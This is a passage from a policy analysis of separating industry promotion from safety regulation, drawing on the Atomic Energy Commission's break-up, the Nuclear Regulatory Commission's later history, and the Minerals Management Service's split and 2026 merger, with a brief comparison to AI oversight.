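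The division that developed reactors also controlled the budget for research on their safety. Its head, Milton Shaw, prioritized the next generation of breeder reactors over those that companies were already building. Separate reporting lines could not help the regulators much while the promoters decided which experiments to fund. Dixy Lee Ray, who succeeded Schlesinger as chairman, took safety research away from Shaw's division in 1973.

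In December 1973 the AEC issued stricter final rules that, among other changes, lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The AEC had responded to the evidence, though its critics thought the new limits were still too weak. By then Nixon had proposed abolishing the agency.

### From proposal to law

President Nixon's first plan, which he put to Congress in March 1971, was to create a Department of Natural Resources that would take over policy and funding for the AEC's research. The plan had little to do with reactor safety, and would have left the AEC otherwise unchanged and still regulating reactors. The bill never got out of committee.

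The second plan, of 29 June 1973, would have broken up the AEC. A new Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) would have taken over its laboratories, along with other agencies' research on coal, solar power and other energy sources. A five-member commission would have kept the AEC's licensing work. Nixon sent this plan to Congress together with one for a large energy department, which proved controversial.

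Arab oil producers began their embargo in October. In a televised address on 7 November, Nixon asked Congress to handle the research agency in a separate bill that could pass quickly. Holifield sponsored the bill in the House, and Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut led the work on it in the Senate. Ribicoff made the conflict-of-interest argument most directly. Edwin Lyman, a nuclear safety specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, quotes him in The Hill's *Conflicts of interest surrounding nuclear laws could undermine US safety* as saying that the same agency had managed the industry's development and regulated it, and that "it is clearly not in the public interest to continue this special relationship".

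Both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Supporters could hope that a separate regulator would make the industry look more trustworthy, while critics hoped it would be stricter. The AEC itself recommended that the president sign the bill. Environmental groups worried, however, that ERDA might stay focused on nuclear power because most of its money and staff would come from the AEC. Ribicoff's subcommittee approved the bill 5–0 in April 1974, and the full committee approved it 10–0 in May.

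President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history by the official historians of the NRC and the Department of Energy. ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy in October 1977.

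### Energy research or conflict of interest?

Government documents put energy research ahead of separating promotion from safety. In the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), the file officials prepared for Ford's signature, the budget director called the separation "a second major purpose" of the bill and "a reform long sought by many groups". The Senate committee called it an "additional purpose".

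The sequence of proposals also suggests that research mattered more to the White House than criticism of the AEC's dual mandate. Critics were already attacking that mandate in 1971, yet Nixon's plan that year left the AEC in charge of regulation. The Senate committee attributed the changes in the 1973 plan to a growing interest in energy research and a wish to make the best use of the AEC's facilities. Giving the laboratories to ERDA meant that another body had to take over licensing. Nixon proposed the split almost four months before the embargo began, so the embargo cannot explain the original decision, but it helps explain why a reform that critics had wanted for years became law within sixteen months.

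The conflict of interest had more influence on the kind of regulator Congress created. Nixon's bill would have renamed the AEC the Nuclear Energy Commission, kept its regulatory staff unchanged and let its commissioners stay without a new Senate vote. It would also have left the regulators dependent on ERDA or outside contractors for safety research. Ribicoff's committee thought this would leave the separation incomplete, so it gave the regulator its own research office with guaranteed access to ERDA's laboratories. The new commission could also license ERDA's demonstration reactors, so it could refuse a project belonging to the government's promoters of nuclear power.

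Other additions would penalize companies and their suppliers for failing to report hazardous defects, and require the commission to tell Congress and the public about abnormal events at nuclear plants. The final Act kept these duties. The committee also wanted the commission to carry out studies for intervenors who made reasonable requests, but the final Act left this out.

The committee described the AEC's regulatory staff as "weak and undernourished", and compared their budget with what the AEC spent on developing civilian reactors.

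| Financial year | Reactor development ($ million) | Regulation ($ million) | Regulation's share | Plants operating, planned or under construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 230 | 9 | 3.8% | 104 |
| 1972 | 260 | 27 | 9.4% | 177 |
| 1974 | 332 | 54 | 14.0% | 247 |

The table only partly supports the committee. Regulation was still a small share of the total in 1974, but its budget had grown sixfold in five years while the number of plants had grown less than two and a half times. Lawsuits, hearings and public criticism had made the AEC spend much more on safety before Congress separated regulation from promotion.

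The split was very unequal. White House officials expected ERDA to have $4,193 million and 7,124 employees in its first year, against about $140 million and 1,900 employees for the NRC. ERDA also inherited about 85,000 contractor employees. Much of its budget paid for nuclear weapons and fuel production, so the gap is weak evidence of whether the NRC had enough money. Nearly all of the NRC's staff came from the AEC, and its first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner.

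The new regulator could still neglect some kinds of safety work in favour of others. An internal AEC study had called the agency's protection of bomb-grade material in private hands "entirely inadequate", partly because regulators gave reactor safety more attention than theft. The multitask problem also existed within regulation, and the committee responded by creating a separate director for security against theft.

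### How far the comparison with AI goes

When Congress broke up the AEC in 1974, it could move an existing regulatory staff of 1,400 that already had the power to refuse permits, inspect plants and order changes. CAISI has no such powers, so moving it out of the Commerce Department would not be enough. Congress would have to create the power to refuse permits as well as decide who should hold it.

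A reactor is also easier to license than an AI model. In 1974 the United States had 43 working reactors, all at known sites, and a new one took years to build. The AEC could refuse a licence before construction and again before operation. AI companies release new models every few months and often change them after release. Once a developer lets the public download a model, no regulator can recall every copy. The closest equivalents to reactor sites are the large data centres used to train frontier models. Few companies can afford them, so a regulator could probably identify most of the important developers. But licensing a data centre would not show what the finished model could do.

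The AEC also had more expertise of its own than the government now has in AI. It had grown out of the government's bomb project, and the Senate committee described its employees as the greatest concentration of scientific and engineering talent in the federal government. Government scientists could challenge a company's safety claims because they had helped to invent the technology. Most of the equivalent experts in AI work for the companies, and CAISI depends on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models. The government therefore has a harder time finding out about dangers than the AEC did, whose main failures came after its experts had raised doubts.

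The AEC's history applies better to AI in one respect. Its episodes of secrecy required only that officials wanted an industry to succeed and controlled the release of a warning. Both conditions can arise in an office that only tests AI systems and issues no licences.

### The case for copying the 1954 Act

Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington national security think tank, draw the opposite lesson. In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), they argue that the United States again faces a great-power rival and a disruptive technology, and needs clear, centralised federal rules that encourage commercial development. Their model is the 1954 Act, which they believe helped America innovate and lead in nuclear technology for generations, safely and securely.

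Some evidence supports this. Under the AEC, companies went from owning no power reactors to ordering more than 200, and no accident at a licensed plant killed a member of the public. Companies also had to satisfy only one federal regulator on radiation safety, rather than fifty states. But the boom was partly due to subsidies and the limit on liability, and many of the reactors ordered were never completed. The AEC expected the country to have 1,000 reactors by 2000, but there were 104. Secrecy also damaged the public trust that the industry depended on.

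Central rules don't require a dual mandate, however. The 1974 Act kept federal licensing and a single national safety regulator, and took away only the regulator's job of promoting the industry. The 1954 Act was also stricter than the word "encourage" suggests, because no company could build or run a reactor without the AEC's permission. An AI law that copied it would require a federal licence for frontier models, which goes much further than the voluntary tests the United States has now.

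## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission after the split

Four of the first five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and nearly all of their staff had worked at the AEC, according to *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026). An accident in 1979 showed that some of the AEC's habits had survived the split. Reactor owners later complained that the NRC had become too cautious. Since 2024, Congress and President Trump have restored part of the agency's promotional role, and in 2026 the Supreme Court made it much easier for a president to dismiss commissioners.

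### The accident at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators did not realise for more than two hours that the reactor was losing coolant, and they cut back the emergency water supply. Part of the core melted, though little radiation escaped. President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate.

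The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that the NRC was "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not put safety first. A serving NRC commissioner had said the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The investigators also found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top" (quoted in Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, 2026).

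One such habit among NRC staff was to label safety problems that affected several plants "generic" and then license each plant without solving them. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that had raised doubts about Fermi 1, asked for more study of possible accidents before the Three Mile Island reactor began commercial operation. The staff treated this as a generic issue, and the NRC licensed the reactor two years later without resolving it.

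The NRC had also missed a closer warning. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio interrupted the emergency water supply during an incident. An NRC inspector raised the matter in 1978, made no progress for about five months, and then met directly with two commissioners. They thought the complaint deserved a closer look, but the meeting took place only a week before the accident. The NRC's published account of Davis-Besse had listed the incident as a valve malfunction and did not mention what the operators did.

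Some of these failures were ordinary bad management. The NRC's offices rarely shared information, and its main inspector for the reactor had recently completed an inspection by reading the owner's records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment. But the multitask model predicts the preoccupation with licensing, because licences were still easier to count than avoided accidents.

The NRC became much stricter after the Three Mile Island accident. It issued no new operating licences until February 1980, which was costly for companies with finished plants. It stationed two resident inspectors at every plant, set up an office to study operating data and tightened its licensing requirements. In 1987 it issued eight times as many fines as in 1978. The accident therefore did at least as much as the 1974 Act to create the strict regulator that the AEC's critics had wanted.

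### The complaint that the NRC is too cautious

Plant owners soon objected that the NRC was enforcing trivial rules. In 1994 several of them hired the consulting firm Towers Perrin, which found that the official rules kept plants safe but that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. In the firm's survey, 41% of plant employees reported retribution for refusing NRC requests. The owners had paid for the study, but the NRC's own inspector general found in 1995 that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to focus on the most important safety issues.

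In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it changed its approach. Two years later the NRC introduced an inspection system that graded problems by their importance for safety. Longstreth and colleagues report that both the industry and a former director of the Union of Concerned Scientists' nuclear safety project praised the system. Reactor owners had a fair complaint, and the NRC could fix it without going back to promoting nuclear power.

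A more serious charge is that the NRC stopped the country from building reactors. According to Trump's 2025 order on the agency, 133 of the reactors the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978 were completed, but only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, cites NuScale, which spent nine years and more than $500 million getting the NRC to certify its small reactor design.

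The Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania illustrates the slowdown. Its first reactor got a construction permit in 1970 and an operating licence in 1976. The second got its construction permit in 1974 but did not get its operating licence until 1987.

However, the slowdown began under the AEC. Longstreth and colleagues found that the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970 because the number of licensing and inspection cases grew sixfold while the staff grew by half. Construction costs also rose quickly in the 1970s, and reactor orders had slowed before Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly, labour was becoming more expensive, and companies had trouble raising money.

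Interest rates make it hard to say how much of the cost was the regulator's fault. Suppose a reactor costs $1 billion before interest, and its owner borrows the money evenly over the construction period.

| Construction time | Total cost at 5% interest | Total cost at 12% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $1.17 billion | $1.46 billion |
| 13 years | $1.41 billion | $2.41 billion |

The extra seven years add $0.24 billion at the lower interest rate and about four times as much, $0.95 billion, at the higher one. A critic of the NRC who blames the delay and a defender who blames the interest rate would therefore both be partly right. The delay itself can have several causes, including new safety rules, poor construction management and owners who slow the work because they no longer need the electricity.

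The attempted revival of nuclear construction in the 2000s is some evidence that demand mattered more than the regulator. By 2010 companies had applied to build 28 reactors, and the NRC had increased its staff by about a third to handle the work. Then a recession slowed the growth in demand, shale gas made electricity cheaper, and the Fukushima accident in Japan renewed public fears. Companies started building four reactors and finished two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Longstreth and colleagues conclude that the revival collapsed before it had fully tested the NRC's rules.

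The NRC's rules added costs at Vogtle. The builders had to make 180 small design changes, each of which went through the NRC's process for amending a licence. That licence was itself a reform meant to help builders. It approved construction and operation together so that the NRC could not demand expensive changes to a finished plant. The NRC has probably made reactors slower and more expensive to build, but nobody has shown that it was the main reason companies stopped building them.

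### Proposals to restore a dual role

Some critics want to reverse the 1974 split. Devanney, an engineer who writes about the cost of nuclear power, argues that a regulator can't balance safety against economy if it isn't responsible for the benefits of nuclear power, and that a safety-only agency ignores the harm from coal plants that run in place of reactors. Devanney recalls an Indonesian regulator who admitted not caring about coal's problems, because the job was to make nuclear power as safe as possible.

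Devanney argues that the United States, France and Japan all built reactors quickly while one organisation handled both promotion and safety, and stagnated after separating them. This historical evidence is weaker than the coal argument, which is strong because air pollution kills people whom a nuclear regulator never has to count. By Devanney's own account, France had almost finished replacing fossil fuels in its electricity supply before it made its regulator fully independent, so it had less left to build. Japan separated the two jobs because of the Fukushima accident, which happened while they were still combined, as Devanney prefers.

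City Journal proposes replacing the five commissioners with one administrator who reports to the Secretary of Energy. It cites the Kemeny Commission, which also wanted a single administrator because it considered a committee too slow to manage safety. But the Kemeny Commission wanted that administrator to run an independent agency. The Department of Energy inherited the AEC's promotional work, so the proposal would put promotion and safety regulation back under one official.

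### How promotion returned

Congress took a smaller step in 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which passed with large majorities from both parties. It requires the NRC to license and regulate efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. It also told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement. In January 2025 the NRC adopted the new version, which says the agency protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. The NRC can still refuse an unsafe project, as regulators can under Britain's growth duty.

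Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). It describes the NRC's "fundamental error" as trying to protect Americans from remote risks "instead of efficiently promoting safe, abundant nuclear energy". Congress had taken the job of promotion away from the nuclear regulator in 1974. The order also says that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", and sets a national goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) lists support for the domestic nuclear industry among its aims.

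The order gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations, and called for binding deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and one year for decisions on keeping existing ones running. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order would cap those fees to enforce the deadlines. If reviewers found a new problem late in a review, the agency might have to study it without payment. The NRC can still refuse an application by the deadline, but reviewers who are short of time are less likely to find the evidence to justify a refusal. The NRC told ExchangeMonitor that it would comply with the order (*Trump wants wide-ranging NRC overhaul within 18 months*, 2025).

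An earlier order, from February 2025, required the NRC and other independent agencies to send their draft rules to the White House for review. According to Longstreth and colleagues, the NRC can therefore no longer show the public early drafts and improve them before formally proposing a rule. People now get 30 days to comment on a complex rule they have not seen before. Longstreth and colleagues want faster licensing but also want the administration to reverse this change, because early criticism saved the NRC from having to propose rules twice.

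The administration is also using other departments to approve reactors. The Department of Energy and the Pentagon have long been able to build reactors for their own purposes, and Trump told them to use those powers for advanced designs. A company that later wants to sell electricity commercially still needs an NRC licence, but Executive Order 14300 told the NRC not to revisit risks that either department had already addressed. The regulator would then rely partly on a promoter's judgement about safety. According to Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, an official from Trump's Department of Government Efficiency reportedly said the NRC would be expected to "rubberstamp" such designs.

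The final rule is more cautious than that remark. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), which carries the NRC's announcement from October, says companies may use the departments' test data but must still prove they meet NRC requirements. They must also identify any differences between the test and commercial reactors that could affect safety.

Two more changes followed in the autumn of 2026. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes new schedules meant to finish most contested hearings in about a year. Hearings will now run alongside the staff's technical review instead of waiting for it. In an investment newsletter from 1 December, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, Gayed (2026) reports that the NRC also moved to end compulsory reviews by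 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards for 85 licence renewals.

Reformers have argued for years that the committee wastes its time on familiar designs, which is probably true of most license renewals. But the Three Mile Island reactor was a conventional design, and three years before it failed, the committee had asked for more study of its possible accidents. The law still requires the committee to review new reactors.

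### The dismissal of Commissioner Hanson

Congress had given NRC commissioners staggered five-year terms and let a president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said he was dismissed without cause. No president had dismissed an NRC commissioner before. Another commissioner resigned in July, and for several months the NRC had only the three members it needs to take a vote. By the end of the year all five seats were full again.

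The Supreme Court settled much of the legal question on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the members of such commissions from dismissal. According to *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, the Court reasoned that the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues in court, so the president must be able to remove its members.

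The ruling dealt only with the FTC, but the NRC, like the FTC, makes rules and decides cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* says the decision "likely" covers other commissions with these powers. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the dissenting justices named the NRC among the agencies affected. The Court allowed an exception for the Federal Reserve in a separate case, *Trump v. Cook*, but it allowed none for nuclear safety. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) calls the NRC a "normal" executive agency under the president's direct control.

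Promotion and safety regulation are still formally separate, because the NRC doesn't fund or sell reactors, but the NRC has lost its independence. The difference between separation and independence matters less than usual, because the president can now dismiss the commissioners and has ordered them to facilitate nuclear power.

### Overdue correction or lost safeguard

Stein, who favours faster licensing, points out that the NRC was never wholly independent. Presidents choose its members and approve its budget, and they have often replaced its chairman. Carter removed Joseph Hendrie as chairman after Three Mile Island, and Reagan reinstated him in 1981, apparently because licensing had slowed. Commissioners have also used their protected positions to do very little. From 2019, they took an average of 270 days to vote on staff proposals, although their own procedures allow 18 to 60. When only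 three commissioners were in office, one could block a decision by not voting.

Reviews have become faster. The NRC finished its technical review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. Rita Baranwal, a former Energy Department official who now works for the reactor company Radiant, said in 2026 that dealing with the NRC "feels like a partnership". Supporters of the changes see this as the end of decades of mutual distrust, but critics of the AEC used to complain about a similar closeness between the regulator and the industry.

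Hanson (2025) argues in *A Sustainable Nuclear Future Requires Transparent Regulation* that the main loss is openness. The NRC holds its licensing meetings in public, publishes technical documents and lets outsiders challenge its conclusions. The Department of Energy has no such obligations. Hanson asks why the department's review would be any faster if it is as rigorous as the NRC's, and argues that if it is less rigorous, the public deserves to know why. Hanson has an obvious personal stake in the argument, but the AEC's unpublished accident study is a good reason to take it seriously.

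Longstreth and colleagues also worry that a start-up that will go bankrupt if it can't build a working reactor has more reason to take risks than the large utilities of the 1970s did. The NRC also has fewer people to catch those risks. Geiger reports that it lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff in 2025, including many of its most senior technical experts.

There has been no accident to suggest that the changes have made reactors less safe, but it is much too early to expect one even if they have. The NRC has not done everything Trump wanted. His order called the standard model of radiation risk scientifically unsound. That model assumes that even tiny doses can cause some harm. In July 2026 the NRC proposed looser rules on reducing small doses but kept the model.

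The NRC began the workshops behind some of its faster reviews in 2024, before Trump's order and Hanson's dismissal. The agency could apparently become quicker while its commissioners still had secure jobs. So although the case for correction is strongest on speed, faster licensing is not evidence for presidential control.

### What a statute can protect

A statute can specify who makes a decision and what they must find first. Only the NRC's commissioners, not the president, can issue a reactor licence, and they must first conclude that the reactor will adequately protect the public. Opponents can ask a court to overturn a licence issued without that finding. Congress can also require hearings, expert reviews and published warnings. These duties apply whoever the commissioners are, though Congress can weaken them and an agency can do only the minimum they require.

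After *Slaughter*, a statute probably can't protect a commissioner from being fired for voting no. Congress can't solve this by rewriting the removal clause, because the Court based its decision on the Constitution. The rule that no more than three commissioners may belong to one party offers little help, because a president could dismiss everyone from the other party and leave their seats empty, and the remaining three would still be a quorum. An AI safety commission that made binding rules and enforced them would have the same weakness.

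No law can guarantee that officials will use their powers well. In 1979 the NRC was legally separate from the promotion of nuclear power and its commissioners were protected from dismissal, yet its staff set aside warnings that interfered with licensing.

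## Offshore drilling: the Minerals Management Service

From 1982 to 2010 a single bureau of the US Interior Department, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and inspected the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010, the department divided the MMS into three bodies. In July 2026 it merged two of them, the leasing and safety bureaus. The Interior secretary at the time made each change by order, whereas Congress had broken up the Atomic Energy Commission by statute.

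### One bureau with three jobs

Before 1982, the Bureau of Land Management held the lease sales, while the Geological Survey supervised drilling and collected royalties, which are the landowner's share of what the oil is worth. The Interior Department combined this work in the Minerals Management Service after congressional hearings about inefficiency. Much of the complaint was that companies were underpaying their royalties.

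In 2008 the Minerals Management Service (MMS) paid out about $23 billion in revenue from leases on land and at sea. It also held Lease Sale 206 that year, which drew a record $3.7 billion in winning bids, including $34 million from BP for the block that contained the Macondo well. The Interior secretary, Dirk Kempthorne, said the agency had "won the championship", according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Supplemental Information Regarding Federal Regulation of Deepwater Drilling* (2010), a memo by the committee's Democratic staff.

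Inspection grew much more slowly. According to the same memo, the Gulf of Mexico had 60 inspectors for almost 4,000 facilities in 2010, nearly the same number of inspectors as in 1985. Over that period the number of producing wells in water deeper than 1,000 feet rose from 65 to 602. The Society of Environmental Journalists reported a slightly different count by an Interior review board: 55 inspectors for 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, or about 55 facilities each, and five inspectors for 23 platforms off the West Coast, or fewer than five each. The multitask model predicts roughly this pattern, since a lease sale produces a figure that a secretary can announce and an inspection usually doesn't.

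### The Macondo well

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in about 5,000 feet of water off Louisiana, lost control of the Macondo well. The rig exploded, eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped before engineers capped the well in July. Carrigan notes in *Reform in Real Time* that the largest US offshore spill until then, from the tanker Exxon Valdez in 1989, was about 250,000 barrels.

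The MMS had received warnings about the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that should seal a well in an emergency. Its last resort is the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut through the drill pipe and close the hole. A report prepared for the MMS in July 2001 recommended two of these rams on every deepwater well, and another in 2002 painted a "grim picture" of how often they would work. The MMS rewrote its drilling rules in 2003 without requiring a second ram. Companies only had to show in their permit applications that the blades could cut the pipe. The drilling engineer for the New Orleans district later testified that nobody had ever told him to look for this information.

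The MMS handled cementing similarly. In 2000 it asked for comments on better ways of cementing wells. A trade group representing 70 companies opposed detailed requirements, and the final rule had none. The year it issued that rule, the MMS also excused most Gulf leaseholders from describing how bad a blowout could be, and BP's plan for Macondo contained no such description.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee staff wrote the memo in an election year and spent most of it on the Bush administration, although they also criticised President Obama's Interior secretary, Ken Salazar. It is also uncertain whether a second ram would have sealed this well. But the MMS, like the Atomic Energy Commission, had learned of a danger and then let the work continue.

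### What the National Commission concluded

Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling in May 2010, and it reported in January 2011. It traced the immediate causes of the blowout to mistakes by BP, the cementing contractor Halliburton, and the rig's owner, Transocean, but it also blamed the government.

The commissioners concluded that mixing the MMS's duties had led "inevitably to internal tensions and a confusion of goals". A 1978 law required the department to develop the seabed quickly and also to protect people and the environment. Pressure for lease revenue and faster permits pushed the MMS towards rapid development. One co-chairman, the former senator Bob Graham, spoke of "revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

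The budget for leasing, environmental work and regulation had shrunk or stood still for twenty years while deepwater production boomed. The agency was also short of expertise, partly because oil companies paid engineers much better. *A New Horizon* (2010), a report by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General based on interviews with more than 140 employees, states that requests to modify wells in the New Orleans district rose by 71% between 2005 and 2009. The district office was receiving ten more requests a week than it could process. Engineers on night duty had no access to the agency's well databases when they took calls from rigs. One described writing down what the operator said and making an educated guess without a technical drawing. The investigators found no evidence that the workload had led to improper approvals, but thought tired engineers were more likely to make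 mistakes.

The commissioners' most specific evidence concerns political direction. Under several administrations, the MMS tried to require companies to run a documented safety management system that also covered their contractors. The industry objected, and no such rule appeared until September 2010. The MMS also proposed to collect more data on accidents, but dropped the proposal after the White House budget office agreed with companies that it would cost too much. Companies therefore had no legal duty to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas. Among comparable countries, the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that companies were not reporting many injuries.

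### The three-way split

Salazar ordered the break-up on 19 May 2010, three days before Obama announced the National Commission, so the commissioners were reviewing a decision already made. NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, a press release from an environmental group, nevertheless credits the split to an independent commission's recommendation.

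| Body | Began work | Took over | Answered to the assistant secretary for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Natural Resources Revenue | October 2010 | Collecting and auditing royalties | Policy, management and budget |
| Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) | October 2011 | Lease sales, resource estimates, environmental reviews | Land and minerals management |
| Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) | October 2011 | Drilling permits, inspections, enforcement | Land and minerals management |

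From June 2010 to October 2011, the MMS was called the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, and it still handled both leasing and safety.

The commissioners called the plan a significant improvement but thought it did too little to protect safety officials from pressure to raise production, because the same official still oversaw both leasing and safety. They wanted a safety agency inside Interior with its own statute, funding from industry fees, and a director with an engineering background and a fixed term of five or six years. Congress did not pass such a law.

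The Interior Department had already undergone a fuller separation in 1977, when Congress moved mine inspection to the Department of Labor and created the Mine Safety and Health Administration. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) cites this precedent in its case for separating safety oversight from resource development.

### Carrigan's challenge

Carrigan rejects the usual account of the MMS, although his own comparison of 144 agencies found that mixed ones scored worse. He set out his case in testimony, articles, the 2017 book and a chapter on whether the industry had captured the bureau, *Captured by Disaster?* (Carrigan 2014).

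The argument starts with a 2008 scandal, when Interior's inspector general reported that MMS officials had taken gifts from oil company employees, used drugs with them and in some cases had affairs with them. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) summarises Carrigan's reply that most of this happened in the revenue unit, whose staff did different work from the regulators, in different places. According to the blog Bud's Offshore Energy, the National Commission's chief counsel looked for ethical lapses that might have contributed to the blowout and found no evidence of any.

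Carrigan then asks why, if revenue collection was undermining safety, Congress had not noticed. For years before the spill, Congress mainly examined whether the MMS was collecting enough money, and paid little critical attention to its regulation. On this view, the MMS neglected safety because the politicians who oversaw it wanted oil and revenue, and reorganising the agency would not change what they wanted. *Why Agencies Fail*, a post on a Middlebury College blog, similarly argues that the MMS was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it hurried BP's permit application through.

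The claim about separation is only partly right. The National Commission accepted that revenue collection had its own division, but the other division, the Office of Energy and Minerals Management, ran both leasing and safety regulation. Carrigan therefore has a good answer to anyone who thinks corrupt royalty collectors corrupted the inspectors, but a weaker one to the commissioners, who worried mainly about the conflict between developing the seabed quickly and drilling it safely. The silence of Congress is also weak evidence, because committees that seldom looked at safety were unlikely to discover that something was undermining it.

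The commissioners' own evidence supports Carrigan on political direction. Congress set the budgets, and the White House helped stop the accident-reporting rule. In 2001 President Bush ordered agencies to speed up energy projects, and the MMS later discounted companies' royalties to encourage drilling. Three weeks before the explosion, President Obama proposed opening more of the coast to drilling.

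The order of events after the spill also supports Carrigan, because it shows that the department could act against the industry's wishes without being reorganised, once the president wanted it to. In September 2010, when one bureau still handled both leasing and safety, the department issued the rule on safety management systems that the industry had resisted for years. By then Salazar had already halted deepwater drilling, including on rigs that had nothing to do with BP, at great cost to the companies and their workers.

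The two explanations are compatible. The pressure came largely from outside the MMS, as Carrigan argues, but no senior official inside it had safety as their only job, which would have given them a reason to object. A separate safety bureau might at least have made such an objection easier to hear.

### The safety bureau's record

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has criticized the separate bureau, BSEE. In 2016 GAO found that BSEE was still investigating accidents under policies written before Deepwater Horizon.

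GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (November 2026) covers preparation for spills. The rules on companies' response plans date from 1997. BSEE began trying to update them soon after it opened in 2011, but in May 2026 a proposed rule that would apply the lessons of Deepwater Horizon was still stalled inside the Interior Department. BSEE runs unannounced exercises to test whether companies can respond to a spill, but it met its target for the most valuable kind only once in seven years. Its officials gave several reasons, including fewer plans to oversee, other priorities and fewer staff.

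The bureau has been busier with work other than preparing for spills. The department counted about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025, when it oversaw nearly 1,300 offshore structures of all kinds. No American spill since 2010 has matched the scale of Macondo, but none before it had either, so this is weak evidence that the split worked.

Separation did not protect BSEE's rules from changes of president. The bureau tightened its requirements for blowout preventers in 2016 under Obama, relaxed some of them in 2019 under Trump and restored some in 2023 under Biden, as one would expect from Carrigan's account. The stalled spill rule also shows the limit of separating two bureaus within one department, because the officials above BSEE could still hold up its work.

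### The merger of 2026

Interior announced on 3 April 2026 that it would combine BOEM and BSEE. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the department expected the change to speed up drilling permits. Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order creating the Marine Minerals Administration on 10 July, effective immediately. Royalty collection stays separate from the new agency.

The order, the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, cites duplicate managers and computer systems in two bureaus that often had offices in the same cities. It also argues that reviews of Deepwater Horizon blamed mainly the companies' operations, "not organizational deficiencies within the former MMS". That fairly describes the National Commission's findings on the immediate causes, but it omits the commission's conclusion that mixed duties had weakened the regulator. The order also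 gives a promotional reason for the merger, which is to advance the administration's "energy dominance and critical minerals priorities".

Jim Noe, an energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), said the merger came from a long discussion about efficiency rather than industry pressure. This is plausible, since people had talked of reuniting the bureaus ever since the split. The merger also fits Carrigan's cycle of combining and splitting agencies. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators of the pre-2010 system have warned that safety oversight could suffer. Rep. Jared Huffman's office reported that senior Democrats have asked the GAO to look into the merger.

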